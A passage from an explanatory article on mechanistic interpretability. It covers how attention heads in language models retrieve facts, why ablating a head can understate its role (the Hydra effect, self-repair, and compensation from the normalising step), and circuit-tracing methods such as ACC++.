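Just two positions preserve much of the effect. At the last subject token, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average before the attention layer raised it to first place. The heads must therefore have selected it from many other facts about the subject instead of copying the strongest one. For 30.2% of these cases in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose OV matrix had the answer among its top ten outputs for a subject token.

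Masking raises the other weights, so some of the damage could come from the extra content the last position then receives. If a sentence starts with its subject and has no BOS token, blocking all the subject tokens may also block the attention sink. But blocking only the last subject token caused most of the damage, so the sink can't easily explain the result. Geva and colleagues warn that information may have moved between the blocked positions in earlier layers. The experiment can show that an edge was critical, but a small effect doesn't show that the information was unimportant.

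The first stage seems to depend on the model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) blocked the output of attention and MLP layers in several model families. In Qwen-based models, early attention layers contributed more than MLPs at the last subject token. The experiment blocked entire layers, so it doesn't identify which attention weights mattered.

### When other parts of the model compensate

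Removing a head changes the input to later layers, which may partly compensate for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports this kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model recalling facts. It compares each layer's direct contribution to the top token's logit with the drop in that logit when the layer is ablated. The drop should be at least as large as the direct contribution, since ablation also removes the layer's indirect contribution, but for most prompts and layers it was smaller. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more than usual. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, could have produced this compensation, but the model was trained without it.

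Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested individual heads on ordinary text, including one million tokens for Pythia-1B. They define self-repair as

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for the other 0.3. This self-repair occurred for many heads in later layers, on the tokens where they contributed most. It was rarely complete and varied a lot from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the loss, and the model did better without the head.

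Wang and colleagues had already seen such "backup" behaviour when GPT-2 chose between two names, and the copy-suppressing head described earlier explains part of it. Similarly, some MLP neurons normally counteract a head's output, and do so less when that output is missing.

Even the final normalising step can compensate. It divides the residual stream by a factor S that grows with the stream's length, and removing a head often shortens the stream. If the factor after the removal is S′, and no later layer responds, then

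change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct contribution

Suppose the logit is 12, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.24 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.27 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this step may account for about 30% of self-repair. The type of ablation matters. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, S shrank in about 91% of cases with resample ablation and in every case with zero ablation.

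A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a head did nothing. Kadem and Zheng describe the simplest case, in which two components do the same job. Removing either one has little effect, so both seem unimportant until someone removes them together. Researchers can ablate groups of heads, or hold later components at their original outputs, to separate a head's contribution from how the rest of the model responds to the ablation. Kamath and colleagues similarly froze the other heads' weights in the Aunt Sally experiment.

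### Starting from heads that matter

Weights are more useful once other evidence has shown that a head affects the output. The ACC++ method of Franco and colleagues, described earlier, starts its circuits from components that contribute directly to the correct answer's logit. The team found that these circuits largely overlapped with ones other researchers had identified by patching and similar interventions, on tasks where a model must choose a name, a later year or a pronoun.

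Franco and colleagues also removed some of the signals their method had identified as causes of attention. When the model had to choose between two names, this often measurably changed its performance, although the residual stream barely changed (its cosine similarity with the original was close to 0.99). Small signals that influence attention can therefore affect the answer. But other components may use the same signals, so some of this change may not have come through the attention weights that the method traced.
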